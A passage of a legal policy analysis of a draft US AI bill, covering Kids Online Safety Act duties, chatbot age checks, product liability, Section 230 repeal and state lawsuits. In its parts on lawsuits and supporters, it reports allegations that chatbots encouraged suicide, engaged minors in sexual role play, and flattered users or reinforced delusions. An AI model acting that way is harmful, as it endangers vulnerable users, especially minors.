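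Design is difficult to separate from content in a recommendation system, because the system's function is to choose content. A company could make autoplay safer by switching it off at midnight, without looking at any videos, but to make recommendations safer it would probably have to decide that some videos are worse for teenagers than others. This is why the free speech objections to KOSA continued after the 2024 revisions.

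The definition also leaves a gap because it excludes features that harm minors without increasing their use of the platform. Disappearing messages, for example, may help someone sell drugs to teenagers, but a company could argue that they don't make teenagers use the app more. The FTC would have to show that they do before it could apply the duty of care to that feature.

Compulsive use, the third harm, may be the easiest to prove. The draft defines it as persistent and repetitive use that "significantly impacts" a major life activity, such as sleeping, learning or socializing. It requires no diagnosis, and much of the evidence would be in the platform's own records. The concession on clinical symptoms therefore protects companies less than it seems to. A regulator who could not prove that a boy had an anxiety disorder might still show that he was scrolling until three every morning. The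 definition also does not require the effect to be harmful. A teenager who plays an online game with friends every evening uses it persistently, and the game affects how he socializes. The text would allow the FTC to treat that as a harm, though it is unlikely to do so.

Title IV's list of harms omits self-injury without suicidal intent, although Title V names it in the criminal offense on chatbots. Such self-injury would count under Title IV only through another harm, such as a depressive disorder related to compulsive use. Many teenagers who cut themselves do not intend to die, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a decision.

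### Default settings and parental tools

The duty of care protects minors as a group and does not depend on what a platform knows about any one user. Most of Title IV's other rules apply only when the platform "knows" a user is a minor, which includes cases where it should have concluded this from objective circumstances. If a girl gives 1990 as her year of birth but her profile mentions sixth grade and her middle school, the platform may well "know" she is a minor. But platforms would not have to collect more age information than they already do, which leaves them some room to avoid learning that a user is a minor.

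Section 413 requires platforms to give known minors easy-to-use settings that:

- limit who can contact them
- hide their personal data from other people
- restrict features that encourage heavy use
- control personalized recommendations
- restrict the sharing of their location

Each of these must default to the most protective option the platform offers. The platform must also let minors limit their time on it.

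Parents get tools of their own, and here the draft separates children under 13 from older minors.

| | Under 13 | Aged 13 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most protective settings by default | Yes | Yes |
| Parent can see privacy and account settings | Yes | Yes |
| Parent can change those settings | Yes | No |
| Parent can see and limit time spent, and restrict purchases | Yes | Yes |
| Parental tools already switched on | Yes | No |
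| Platform must seek a parent's consent at sign-up | Yes | No |
| Market research on the user | Banned | Only with a parent's consent |

The draft is unclear about who may loosen a 15-year-old's default settings. The section makes an exception only where a parent has enabled a different setting, but the parental tools only let that parent view the settings. The more natural reading is that the teenager may change them, because a default is only a starting point and the draft elsewhere requires controls that can "enable or disable safeguards". On that reading, a 15-year-old could turn off most of the protections in a few minutes, though the platform could not encourage this or design its menus to steer users toward it.

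Parents would not be able to use parental tools to monitor a child secretly, because a platform would have to tell the minor when the tools are on and what they control. Section 413 would not require the platform to show parents a child's messages, searches, contacts or browsing.

The draft also bars platforms from helping anyone advertise narcotics, cannabis, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to users they know are minors. Platforms must clearly label other advertisements shown to these minors, including paid endorsements by other users.

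### Complaints, audits and market research

Under the draft, anyone could report harm to a minor, with or without an account. A platform that averages more than 10 million active US users a month would have to give a substantive answer within 10 days, and a smaller one within 21. If a report involves an imminent threat to a minor's safety, the platform would have to respond as quickly as the threat requires. The platform would not have to agree with the report or remove anything, but a substantive answer would still be a real change for a parent whose complaints have brought only automatic replies.

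Platforms above the same threshold must also publish a yearly report based on an independent audit, but only if they mainly provide a forum for users' own content. This requirement would cover a large social network but not a messaging app or an ordinary online game, even one with 50 million users.

The report must include how many users the platform knows to be minors and the median and average time they spend on it by day, week and month. It must also describe the features that prolong use and evaluate whether the safeguards work. Auditors must consult parents and youth experts and consider signs of a user's age beyond the age the user declared. The platform must give the auditors all relevant information.

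These reports would make the duty of care easier to enforce by putting foreseeable harms on record. The draft would produce this kind of evidence about social networks but not chatbots, because Blackburn dropped the risk assessments she had proposed for AI platforms.

Section 416 bans "market or product-focused research" on children under 13 and requires a parent's verifiable consent for such research on other minors. The draft does not define the phrase, so the ban arguably covers studies of whether a feature harms children as well as its obvious target, company studies of what will keep them scrolling. If read this broadly, the ban would discourage the kind of internal research that led to the 2021 hearings and to KOSA. The FTC could reduce the problem by stating that it will not treat safety research as market research, although its guidance would not bind the courts.

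Title IV also sets up an 11-member advisory council to report to Congress on online risks to minors. Its members include a parent, a young person and representatives of platforms and games.

### The choice of feed

A separate part of Title IV, called Filter Bubble Transparency, covers users of every age. It applies to social networks and other forums for user-generated content, but not to messaging apps or most games. A covered platform that uses personal data to rank content must tell users so if they did not supply the data for that purpose, and must let them switch easily to a feed that doesn't use that data. It may not charge them more or refuse them service for switching.

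The draft lets the alternative algorithm use personal data, including a person's search terms, saved preferences, approximate location and the accounts he or she follows, although Blackburn's March press release described it as an algorithm that does not use personal data. It may not use browsing history, past locations or anything the platform has inferred. After switching, a woman who follows cooking channels could still get cooking videos, but the platform could not recommend weight-loss videos based on her having paused over one the week before.

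Section 413 also gives known minors the right to turn off personalized recommendations and see posts in chronological order. Platforms would apparently have to start them on the chronological feed, since the most protective setting must be the default. A feed that ranks posts by a user's age is not "personalized" under section 413, but it can count as using personal data under the rules for all users. A platform that built an age-based feed for its teenagers might therefore have to offer them another feed as well.

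### Why most chatbots fall outside Title IV

Title IV does not mention chatbots, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is a covered platform or part of one. One of the four kinds of covered platform, video streaming services, clearly does not apply to chatbots.

An "online platform" must predominantly provide "a community forum for user-generated content". A conversation with an AI assistant about algebra is not a community forum because nobody else sees it, and the software writes half of the content.

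"Messaging application" is a closer fit, because people do send messages to chatbots and the draft doesn't define the term. An attorney for a family could argue that it covers any app in which users exchange messages, even with a chatbot. But the rest of the subtitle is written for communication between people. The first safeguard, for example, limits the ability of "other users or visitors" to contact a minor. A court would probably limit the term to messaging between people.

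To count as an "online video game", a game must connect to the internet and let users upload their own content, buy things within the game or talk to each other. An AI adventure game that sells extra characters might qualify. A companion app that sells a monthly subscription probably would not, unless a court treated it as a video game.

Title IV therefore probably doesn't cover a standalone chatbot, even if most of its users are 14. It does apply if a company puts the same chatbot inside a social network, because the network is a covered platform and a friendly AI character that keeps teenagers on it longer fits the definition of a design feature. The network would have to take reasonable care that the character did not contribute to any of the seven harms.

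Apps that let users create AI characters and publish them for others to talk to are harder to classify. The characters are user-generated content, and a public gallery of them somewhat resembles a community forum. But to be covered, an app must "predominantly" provide that forum, and the company could argue that users spend nearly all their time in private conversations. The outcome might depend on usage figures that only the company has.

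Because of this gap, most of the draft's protections on AI would come from Titles I and V, but neither replaces KOSA's more ordinary protections. The parents of a 14-year-old who uses a general assistant for two hours a night would have no right under the draft to see or limit that time, though they would have both rights if the child spent it on a social network. The assistant's maker would also not have to answer their complaints within 10 or 21 days or undergo a yearly audit.

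The Senate Commerce Committee's August package would address part of this by requiring AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's access to and use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Blackburn could get a similar result in her own draft by adding AI chatbots to the list of covered platforms, although some of KOSA's safeguards, such as limits on contact from other users, would be irrelevant to chatbots.

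### Where the titles do not fit together

Under section 422, nothing in KOSA's main part requires a platform to verify ages, but Title V requires every chatbot company to do so. The two rules don't legally conflict, because section 422 limits only its own subtitle, but many companies would be subject to both. A social network with a built-in assistant would have to check the age of everyone who used the assistant, though not of its other users. It would then know which assistant users were minors and would have to give them KOSA's default settings. A network that wanted to know less about its users' ages would have a reason to remove the assistant or offer it as a separate product.

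Title V requires a company only to sort users into those over and under 18, but KOSA's protections end when a user turns 17. If a check shows that a user is under 18, the company still can't tell from it whether KOSA applies. The simplest solution would be to give every user under 18 the protective settings, which the draft allows.

The titles also treat parents differently. Title IV would let a parent relax a 12-year-old's settings on a social network, while Title V would not let a parent allow even a 17-year-old to use an AI companion.

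Title IV would also require the Secretary of Commerce to report within a year on whether phones and operating systems could verify ages, including the risks to privacy and the effect on small companies. Title V would require chatbot companies to start checking ages after 180 days, so most would probably have paid for a system before the report came out.

Section 422 also provides that KOSA's main part does not expand, limit or alter Section 230. In S. 1748, this provision would have let platforms keep their existing defense against suits over user posts. But Title III of the draft repeals Section 230 two years after enactment, and the provision would then refer to a law that no longer existed. A senator who voted for KOSA in 2024 partly because it left Section 230 alone could not assume that the draft does the same.

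The most serious mismatch is in Title I, where the enforcement clause appears to come from KOSA. The clause lets a state attorney general sue when "a covered platform" has violated the title. But Title I places its duty on chatbot developers, and the draft defines "covered platform" only for KOSA's main part. If a court borrowed that definition, attorneys general could sue a social network over its built-in chatbot but not the maker of a standalone chatbot, the kind of company Title I most obviously concerns. A court might decide that Congress could not have meant this and read "covered platform" as "developer". Blackburn could remove the doubt by replacing the term before introducing the bill.

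## Who could sue: state attorneys general, federal agencies and families

Blackburn's draft would let state attorneys general sue under four titles, with different powers in each. The stray term "covered platform" in Title I matters because it appears in the clause that would let states recover money from chatbot developers.

| Title | What a state attorney general could sue over | What the state could get | Court |
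|---|---|---|---|
| I | Breach of the chatbot duty of care, although the clause names a "covered platform" and the duty falls on developers | Injunction, damages, restitution, other relief | Federal or state |
| IV, Kids Online Safety Act | Breach of sections 413 to 415 (safeguards and parental tools, disclosures, public reports) | Injunction, damages, restitution, other relief | Federal or state |
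| V, GUARD Act | Any violation of the title | Injunction only | Federal or state |
| VII, AI LEAD Act | Harm from AI products, and banned contract terms | Injunction, damages, restitution, legal costs, other relief | Federal only |

None of the four titles expressly lets a state collect civil penalties, which a company pays to the government even if no one can prove a loss. To win damages, a state would have to show what its residents had lost.

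Under Title IV, a state could sue a social network that gave the parents of a 12-year-old no way to limit her time on it. But only the FTC could enforce the duty of care in section 412, the limits on market research and the requirement to offer a choice of feed.

Most states ban unfair business practices, and an attorney general might argue that breaching the federal duty of care in section 412 is unfair under state law. Section 419(b)(6) blocks that argument by providing that a violation of section 412 "shall not form the basis of liability" in such a suit. A state could still sue over a feature such as autoplay if it relied on its own standard of unfairness, though the company would probably argue that the state was in fact enforcing the federal duty. The limit applies only to attorneys general, so a family suing for negligence could still try to use a breach of section 412 as evidence.

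Under Title V, a state could sue to stop a companion app from admitting minors, but it could not recover anything for minors the app had already harmed. The states' power is wider than the federal government's in one respect, because they could sue over a violation of "this title", while the US Attorney General could bring civil suits only over sections 503 and 504. A state could therefore argue that it may seek an injunction against a chatbot that encourages suicide, which section 502 makes a crime.

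### State suits and the FTC

Under both Title I and Title IV, a state must send the FTC written notice and a copy of its complaint before filing suit. If its attorney general decides that this is not feasible, perhaps because the state needs an emergency order, the state may send them when it files.

The FTC may then join the case as an intervenor. It can move the case from state to federal court, argue any issue and appeal. It could, for example, oppose a state's view of what reasonable care requires.

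The FTC's power to move cases to federal court probably matters less than it seems, because the company being sued can usually do the same when a suit is based on federal law. An attorney general who wants a state judge would do better to sue under state law alone.

While an FTC suit is pending, no state may start its own suit under the same title against the same defendant for the same violation. Suppose Ohio sues a chatbot developer in February and the FTC sues it in March over the same failure to test for self-harm. Ohio can continue, because the bar applies only to new suits. In April, Texas could not sue the developer over that failure under Title I, but it could sue a different developer, or sue this one over a different breach or under Texas law. A slow FTC case could delay other states' suits for years, and the draft gives those states no say in how the FTC settles it.

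Titles V and VII have no such rules. A state that the FTC had blocked from suing under Title I could still sue the same developer for product liability under Title VII.

### Federal penalties

The FTC would treat a violation of Title I or IV as a violation of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It could seek redress for consumers, and civil penalties if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, and courts must consider how blameworthy the company was and what it can afford to pay.

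The US Attorney General would enforce Title V, and the FTC has no role in it. The Attorney General could issue subpoenas, write regulations and sue in federal court for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. Federal prosecutors would also handle criminal cases under section 502. The consequences of breaking Title V would therefore depend heavily on the Justice Department's priorities.

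It would also depend on what counts as one violation, which the text does not define. Its only sentence on the question is circular: each violation "shall be considered a separate violation". Suppose a companion app checks nobody's age, and 10,000 minors use it 30 times each. The maximum penalty could be any of these:

- $100,000, if the missing age check is a single violation.
- $1 billion, if each minor counts (10,000 × $100,000).
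- $30 billion, if each session counts (300,000 × $100,000).

The most natural reading seems to be that each minor counts as one violation, because section 503 requires a check for each account and section 504 requires a company to keep "the minor" away from companions. But the required notices must recur during a conversation, so a company that left them out could commit several violations with one user in one evening. Title V also doesn't list factors for judges to consider when setting a penalty below the maximum. Blackburn could fix much of this by copying the FTC Act's rules.

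Title VII also mentions civil penalties in suits by the US Attorney General but doesn't specify an amount, so a court would have little basis for choosing one.

### What families could claim under Title VII

Title VII is the only one of these titles that gives families their own right to sue. Roll Call traces it to a bill by Durbin, cosponsored by Hawley, that would classify AI systems as products. Product liability law developed around physical goods. Software companies often argue that they provide a service instead, but this classification would defeat that argument for AI.

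An individual, a legal representative such as a parent, or a group suing as a class could bring a case in federal court. The harm need not be physical. Title VII also covers financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

1. Careless design. The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system, which includes choosing its training data, testing it and fine-tuning it.
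2. Failure to warn. The developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
3. Breach of an express warranty. The system did not match a definite statement about it, such as an advertisement calling a companion safe for teenagers.
4. A dangerous defect. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is liable even if it took all possible care and even if the user misused the system in a foreseeable way.

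Whichever ground the family sues on, it must show that the failure was more likely than not a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold the developer responsible. This is harder to prove than the "contributing factor" test in Title I. But the draft says "a" proximate cause, so the failure need not be the only one, and a developer could not avoid liability just by showing that a teenager also had troubles at school.

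A family that alleges careless design must usually also prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, for example by pointing to a rival chatbot that ends role-play when a user mentions suicide. The draft applies this requirement only to claims of careless design. Read literally, it would let a family avoid the requirement by alleging a dangerous defect instead, which also would not require proof of carelessness. Developers would contest that reading, since it makes the strictest form of liability the easiest to establish.

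*Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) calls the liability rules a "fundamental shift" and advises companies to review their testing, records and insurance. The size of the shift depends partly on a clause that applies when an AI system violates an "applicable" product safety statute or regulation. A court must then treat the system as defective with respect to the risks that the law was meant to reduce. The draft doesn't define such statutes. If Title V is one, a family could use a missing age check to prove that an AI companion was defective, even though only governments can sue under Title V itself. Compliance would help a developer's defense but would not guarantee that it won.

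#### Rules that favor minors

A developer normally need not warn users about an open and obvious risk. Title VII presumes that a risk is not open and obvious to a user under 18. If a 16-year-old became dependent on an AI companion, its maker would have to show that the risk was obvious to use this defense, presumably with evidence about ordinary users of that age. The presumption applies only to failure to warn, and the family would still have to prove that the missing warning was a proximate cause of the harm.

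People have four years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period pauses while the injured person is under 18. If a girl is 14 when her family discovers that a chatbot harmed her, she could sue until she turns 22. Her parents could also claim for their own losses, but their four years would start at the time of the discovery. The draft does not specify how the pause works if the child has died.

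Developers could not use their terms of service to waive a user's rights, unreasonably limit their own liability or rule out "any forum or procedure". The last phrase seems to cover common clauses that send disputes to private arbitration instead of court or ban class actions. But a separate federal law protects arbitration agreements, and the Supreme Court has looked for clear wording from Congress before setting that law aside. Title VII never mentions arbitration, so companies would probably first contest whether the ban covers arbitration clauses. An attorney general could challenge a banned clause without waiting for it to block an injured person's claim.

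A business that only deploys an AI system is generally not liable for the developer's mistakes unless it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a family may recover from the deployer instead. A company that writes its own code for a companion app built on another company's model is probably also a developer, because the definition includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system.

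### What repealing Section 230 would add

Repealing Section 230 would remove a defense without creating a new claim. A teenager whose social network ignored repeated reports of harassment could sue it for negligence, but she would still have to show that state law required the network to protect her. The draft doesn't settle whether the repeal would apply to posts made before it took effect. Courts usually presume that new laws are not retroactive.

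Section 230 protects platforms whether they leave material up or remove it in good faith. Under Title IV, the bill's safeguards do not prevent a platform from blocking material harmful to minors, but this provision would not protect the platform from a suit by the person who posted it. Repealing Section 230 could therefore expose platforms to suits over either decision, although users who sue over deleted posts would often struggle to find a legal claim.

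The effect on chatbots is less certain because it is disputed whether Section 230 protects their output. The law covers information that comes from "another" person. A family would argue that a chatbot's answer comes from the company, because the company's model composed it. The company could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to the user's own words, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) lists Section 230 defenses among the issues in a growing number of suits, including one by the family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

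The family has the better argument when a chatbot writes new sentences. Blackburn's definition of a chatbot as software that produces "new expressive content" supports that argument. The argument is harder to make when a user created the character. The law firm Dechert describes a suit that Pennsylvania and its medical licensing board filed in May 2026 over "Emilie", a user-created character on Character.AI that allegedly offered psychiatric assessments and claimed to have practiced psychiatry for seven years. A company in that position could say that the false credentials came from the user, and a court might have to decide how much of the conversation came from the user's description and how much from the model.

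Repealing Section 230 would end this dispute, but only about 18 months after Title VII took effect. Until then, companies could still raise it as a defense to the new product liability claims, since no clause in Title VII prevents that.

### Two teenagers, one app and one social network

Suppose every title of the bill is in force, including the repeal of Section 230, and a 15-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy in the same state develop eating disorders. Each used a standalone companion app that praised them for skipping meals and never checked their ages. Each also used a social network that knew their ages, kept recommending videos about extreme diets and gave them no protective settings.

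| Product and law | Who could sue | For what | Girl, 15 | Boy, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, Title I | FTC; the state, if a court reads "covered platform" as "developer" | FTC: penalties and redress. State: injunction and damages | Yes | Yes |
| App, Title V | US Attorney General; the state | US: penalties and restitution. State: injunction | Yes | Yes |
| App, Title VII | The families; the state; US Attorney General | Damages and injunction | Yes | Yes |
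| Network, Title IV duty of care | FTC | Penalties and redress | Yes | No |
| Network, Title IV safeguards | FTC; the state | FTC: penalties and redress. State: injunction and damages | Yes | No |
| Network, Title VII | The families; the state; US Attorney General | Damages and injunction | Probably | Probably |
| Network, state law | The families; the state | Depends on the state | Yes | Yes |

The boy's age makes no difference to the case against the app, but he would not have any of Title IV's protections for minors in the case against the network, because those protections end at 17. He could still use the right to a different feed, which has no age limit, but only the FTC could enforce it.

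The draft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A feed that chooses diet videos for a teenager appears to fit that definition, so Title VII may apply to the network. If so, both families could sue the network over a defective recommendation system, even though the Kids Online Safety Act gives families no right to sue.

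The girl's family might also argue that section 412 is a product safety law, which would make any feed that breaches the duty of care automatically defective. Her state's attorney general could make the same argument, because section 419(b)(6) restricts only suits under state law and Title VII is federal. A court might well refuse to let Title VII undo a limit that Congress had written into Title IV. But if it accepted the argument, states would regain much of the power over the duty of care that they lost in the 2024 revisions.

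The companies that run the app and the network would each blame the other. The families would need medical records, chat logs and viewing histories to show that each product was a proximate cause. The families would have time to collect this evidence, since both teenagers could sue until at least age 22.

### What attorneys general have done under existing law

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the heads of Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies about children's safety with chatbots, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, was one of the four who led the effort. In December, a coalition of 42 wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The coalition asked the companies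 to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

On 8 January, before the deadline, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI and a recipient of the December letter. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called this the first chatbot harm case by a state. Kentucky sued under its consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others, and sought at least $2,000 per violation, as Legal Reader reported. It also asked the court to bar the company from deceptive or unfair practices, according to the Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Character.AI said it had already gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for US users under 18.

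On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten-count complaint names chief executive Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims include negligence and strict product liability, so Florida is already testing under state law much of what Title VII would put into federal law. The state also wants a court order barring the collection of certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*).

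Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: West Virginia, Nebraska, Montana, Kansas, Iowa, Idaho, Arkansas and Arizona. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves or others and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing.

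OpenAI points to protections it has built for children, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers released in August. All the states' allegations may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That timing would not prevent penalties for earlier conduct but could weaken the case for new safeguards. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended.

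The largest result so far came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The states won it without a federal duty of care, which weakens the argument that they need Blackburn's draft to hold large companies to account. But the settlement came almost three years after 42 attorneys general began suing Meta in 2023, and the settlement's safety measures bind only Meta. Title IV would apply its rules to every covered platform from the start.

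Chatbot settlements have been private. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its platform for sale along with users' private conversations. The conversations came from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale. They argued that state law bars the company from selling such data, particularly minors' chats, and that any buyer must keep the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require.

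Blackburn's draft would not have helped the states much with their concern about data. Title V bans the sale of information a company collects to verify ages, but none of the five children's titles has a specific rule on selling chat histories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) pointed out that Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The draft would have helped the states with this other concern, because Section 504 would bind any owner.

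Character.AI announced on 2 December that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Character.AI's chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards.

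Title VII's rule on insolvent developers would not help families here, because Character.AI both built and ran its product and there may be no separate deployer to sue. Families would have to claim against the bankrupt company alongside its other creditors. The two bids total about $52 million, which 26,000 violations would use up at Kentucky's minimum penalty of $2,000 each.

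## Supporters and critics of the child safety provisions

Supporters and critics of Blackburn's draft both expect it to produce more lawsuits. Supporters think companies will neglect children's safety until doing so costs them money. Critics think the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to restrict what everyone, including adults, can read and use.

### Who has endorsed the draft

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, lists 22 organizations and a former FBI agent as supporters. Ten of the organizations represent songwriters, authors, film studios, news publishers and other copyright owners, and none of their statements mentions children. Encode AI, an AI safety group, praised Blackburn's attention to national security.

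Fewer of the listed groups focus mainly on children or families. They include ParentsSOS, run by bereaved parents; the online child safety campaigns Enough Is Enough and Wired Human; and two conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and Concerned Women for America. The list is therefore weaker evidence of support for the children's titles than its length suggests.

### The case for liability

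Blackburn (2026), in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technology companies should have to prevent foreseeable harm to their customers, just as companies that sell coffee pots, run theme parks or fill prescriptions must. She says that social media companies deliberately built endless scrolling and notifications to addict children, and that chatbots have since drawn children into sexual role play and encouraged users to kill themselves.

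ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* replies that a duty of care is much less clear online, where no existing case law defines it. It argues that a company facing two such duties without Section 230 would spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety features. The duties would certainly be unclear in the first years, but this objection is stronger against Title I, which never defines "harm", than against KOSA in Title IV. *Profile in Cowardice* (2026), an attack on the draft by the small-government Taxpayers Protection Alliance, wrongly complains that KOSA's duty covers "undefined harms", when section 412 lists seven specific harms.

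Blackburn overstates her case too when she calls technology the one exception. In the same article, she welcomes verdicts that juries in California and New Mexico reached against social media companies under existing law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Four ‘C’heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* makes a more modest and better argument. It concedes that Title VII "largely tracks" state laws that people are already using to sue, and says a federal standard would make such suits simpler and clearer.

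The bereaved parents want a law that prevents deaths, because a lawsuit comes too late to save the child. Maurine Molak, whose son David died at 16 after relentless online bullying, co-founded ParentsSOS. She calls KOSA the "gold standard" for protecting children and says that combining it with safeguards on AI would be a "game changer". KOSA, which covers severe harassment, and the repeal of Section 230 are the parts of the draft relevant to a case like David's, while the chatbot titles would not have helped him.

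#### Companions

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) offers the most specific evidence that companies will not restrain themselves. It cites internal documents in which Meta treated "sensual" conversations between its chatbots and minors as acceptable. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, published by IFS, quotes a passage that allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness. A company that writes such a rule has made a bad decision deliberately, so it is hard to argue that its own judgment is enough protection.

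ITIF doesn't defend such conversations but argues that a ban on companions would also end uses that help young people, such as getting help with schoolwork, practicing social skills or seeking emotional support without fear of judgment. It adds that American companies would stop developing companions suited to children and that foreign competitors would take over the market.

The Meta documents support a rule against sexual conversations with minors, which Title V also contains, more directly than they support a ban on every companion. But ITIF's point about foreign competitors is weak, since the ban would apply to anyone who offers a companion in the United States. Title VII would also make foreign developers easier to sue by requiring them to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), an otherwise hostile analysis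 from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises this requirement. A court order might still be hard to enforce against a company with no American assets.

#### Section 230 as a deadline

IFS defends the two-year delay before the repeal of Section 230 as a way to force the industry to negotiate, because companies the law now protects from liability would have a reason to help Congress write a replacement before the repeal took effect. Jason Frost, the chief executive of Wired Human, says Section 230 has enabled harm to children since 1996 and that Congress should not let the same thing happen with AI.

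The Taxpayers Protection Alliance expects repeal to leave platforms with two bad options, moderating nothing or cracking down on what users say. ITIF predicts a flood of weak lawsuits. It says online services would win most of them under the First Amendment, but only after expensive litigation that some smaller services could not survive.

The deadline would work only if Congress could agree on a replacement within two years, and Congress has spent more than four years on KOSA without passing it. Without an agreement, the repeal would take effect anyway. Support for repeal is also doubtful in the Senate. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that senators of both parties appeared hesitant to end the law at a hearing on the day Blackburn released the draft.

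### What the polls asked

Blackburn writes that 86% of Americans want technology companies held accountable for their role in social media addiction. She doesn't name the poll, but the figure matches *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), which YouGov conducted for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), which supports the draft, sponsored three other polls. Its "9-to-1" headline came from the first, in September 2025. The second, in November, was about state laws and appears in *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the third, a larger survey, in January.

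Two more polls are useful for comparison. *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) comes from the National Parents Union, an advocacy group that opposes the House's rival package. Pew Research Center (2026), which takes no position on legislation, asked about age checks.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project, February 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should "Big Tech" be held accountable for what the trial of Meta and Google has revealed? | 86% agreed |
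| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | 2,000 voting-age Americans | Should families be able to sue an AI company whose products contributed to harms such as a child's suicide? | 90% agreed |
| The same poll | The same | Should Congress first protect children from AI harms, or stop state AI laws that could burden companies? | 90% chose children |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Should Congress use a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |
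| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Registered voters, in a survey of almost 6,200 people | What do you think of children having AI friends or companions? | 63% opposed, including 23% who would allow exceptions |
| National Parents Union, March 2026 | Parents | Should minors need a parent's permission to use an AI chatbot? | 79% yes |
| Pew Research Center, May–June 2026 | 9,750 adults | Should social media companies require people to verify their age? | 78% in favor, 10% opposed |

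Blackburn's 86% is the least informative figure. Before asking the question, YouGov told people that Meta and Google were on trial for allegedly designing products to addict children, and that internal documents showed the companies had buried research on the damage. This introduction probably encouraged people to agree, though 9% still disagreed. The question mentions neither AI nor any proposed law, so the result cannot show support for a ban on AI companions, although Blackburn cites it right after describing the ban.

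The IFS question about suing is much closer to the draft, because Title VII would give families that right. Its question about priorities is less useful, because people had to choose between protecting children from suicide and protecting companies from state laws, and hardly anyone would choose the second. IFS later described the second option as advancing the AI industry's growth, which is not quite what it asked. In another question, 90% agreed that AI companies should have to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. This *duty of loyalty* is stricter than the duty of care in Title I.

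Support for the ban looks weaker than supporters suggest. If 63% oppose companions for children but 23% would allow exceptions, only about 40% oppose them without exception, and Title V has no exceptions. Most parents polled by the National Parents Union want to decide whether their child uses a chatbot at all, but the draft would let a 14-year-old use an ordinary chatbot without their permission and would not let them approve a companion. In the same poll, 84% wanted a legal right to limit the topics a chatbot can discuss with their child, but none of the five children's titles provides one.

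Pew worded its question neutrally, so the 78% support it found is good evidence that people like the idea of age checks. But the question was about social media, where KOSA requires no age checks, and it did not mention showing identity documents. Support might be lower for a rule that required every adult to prove their age before using a chatbot.

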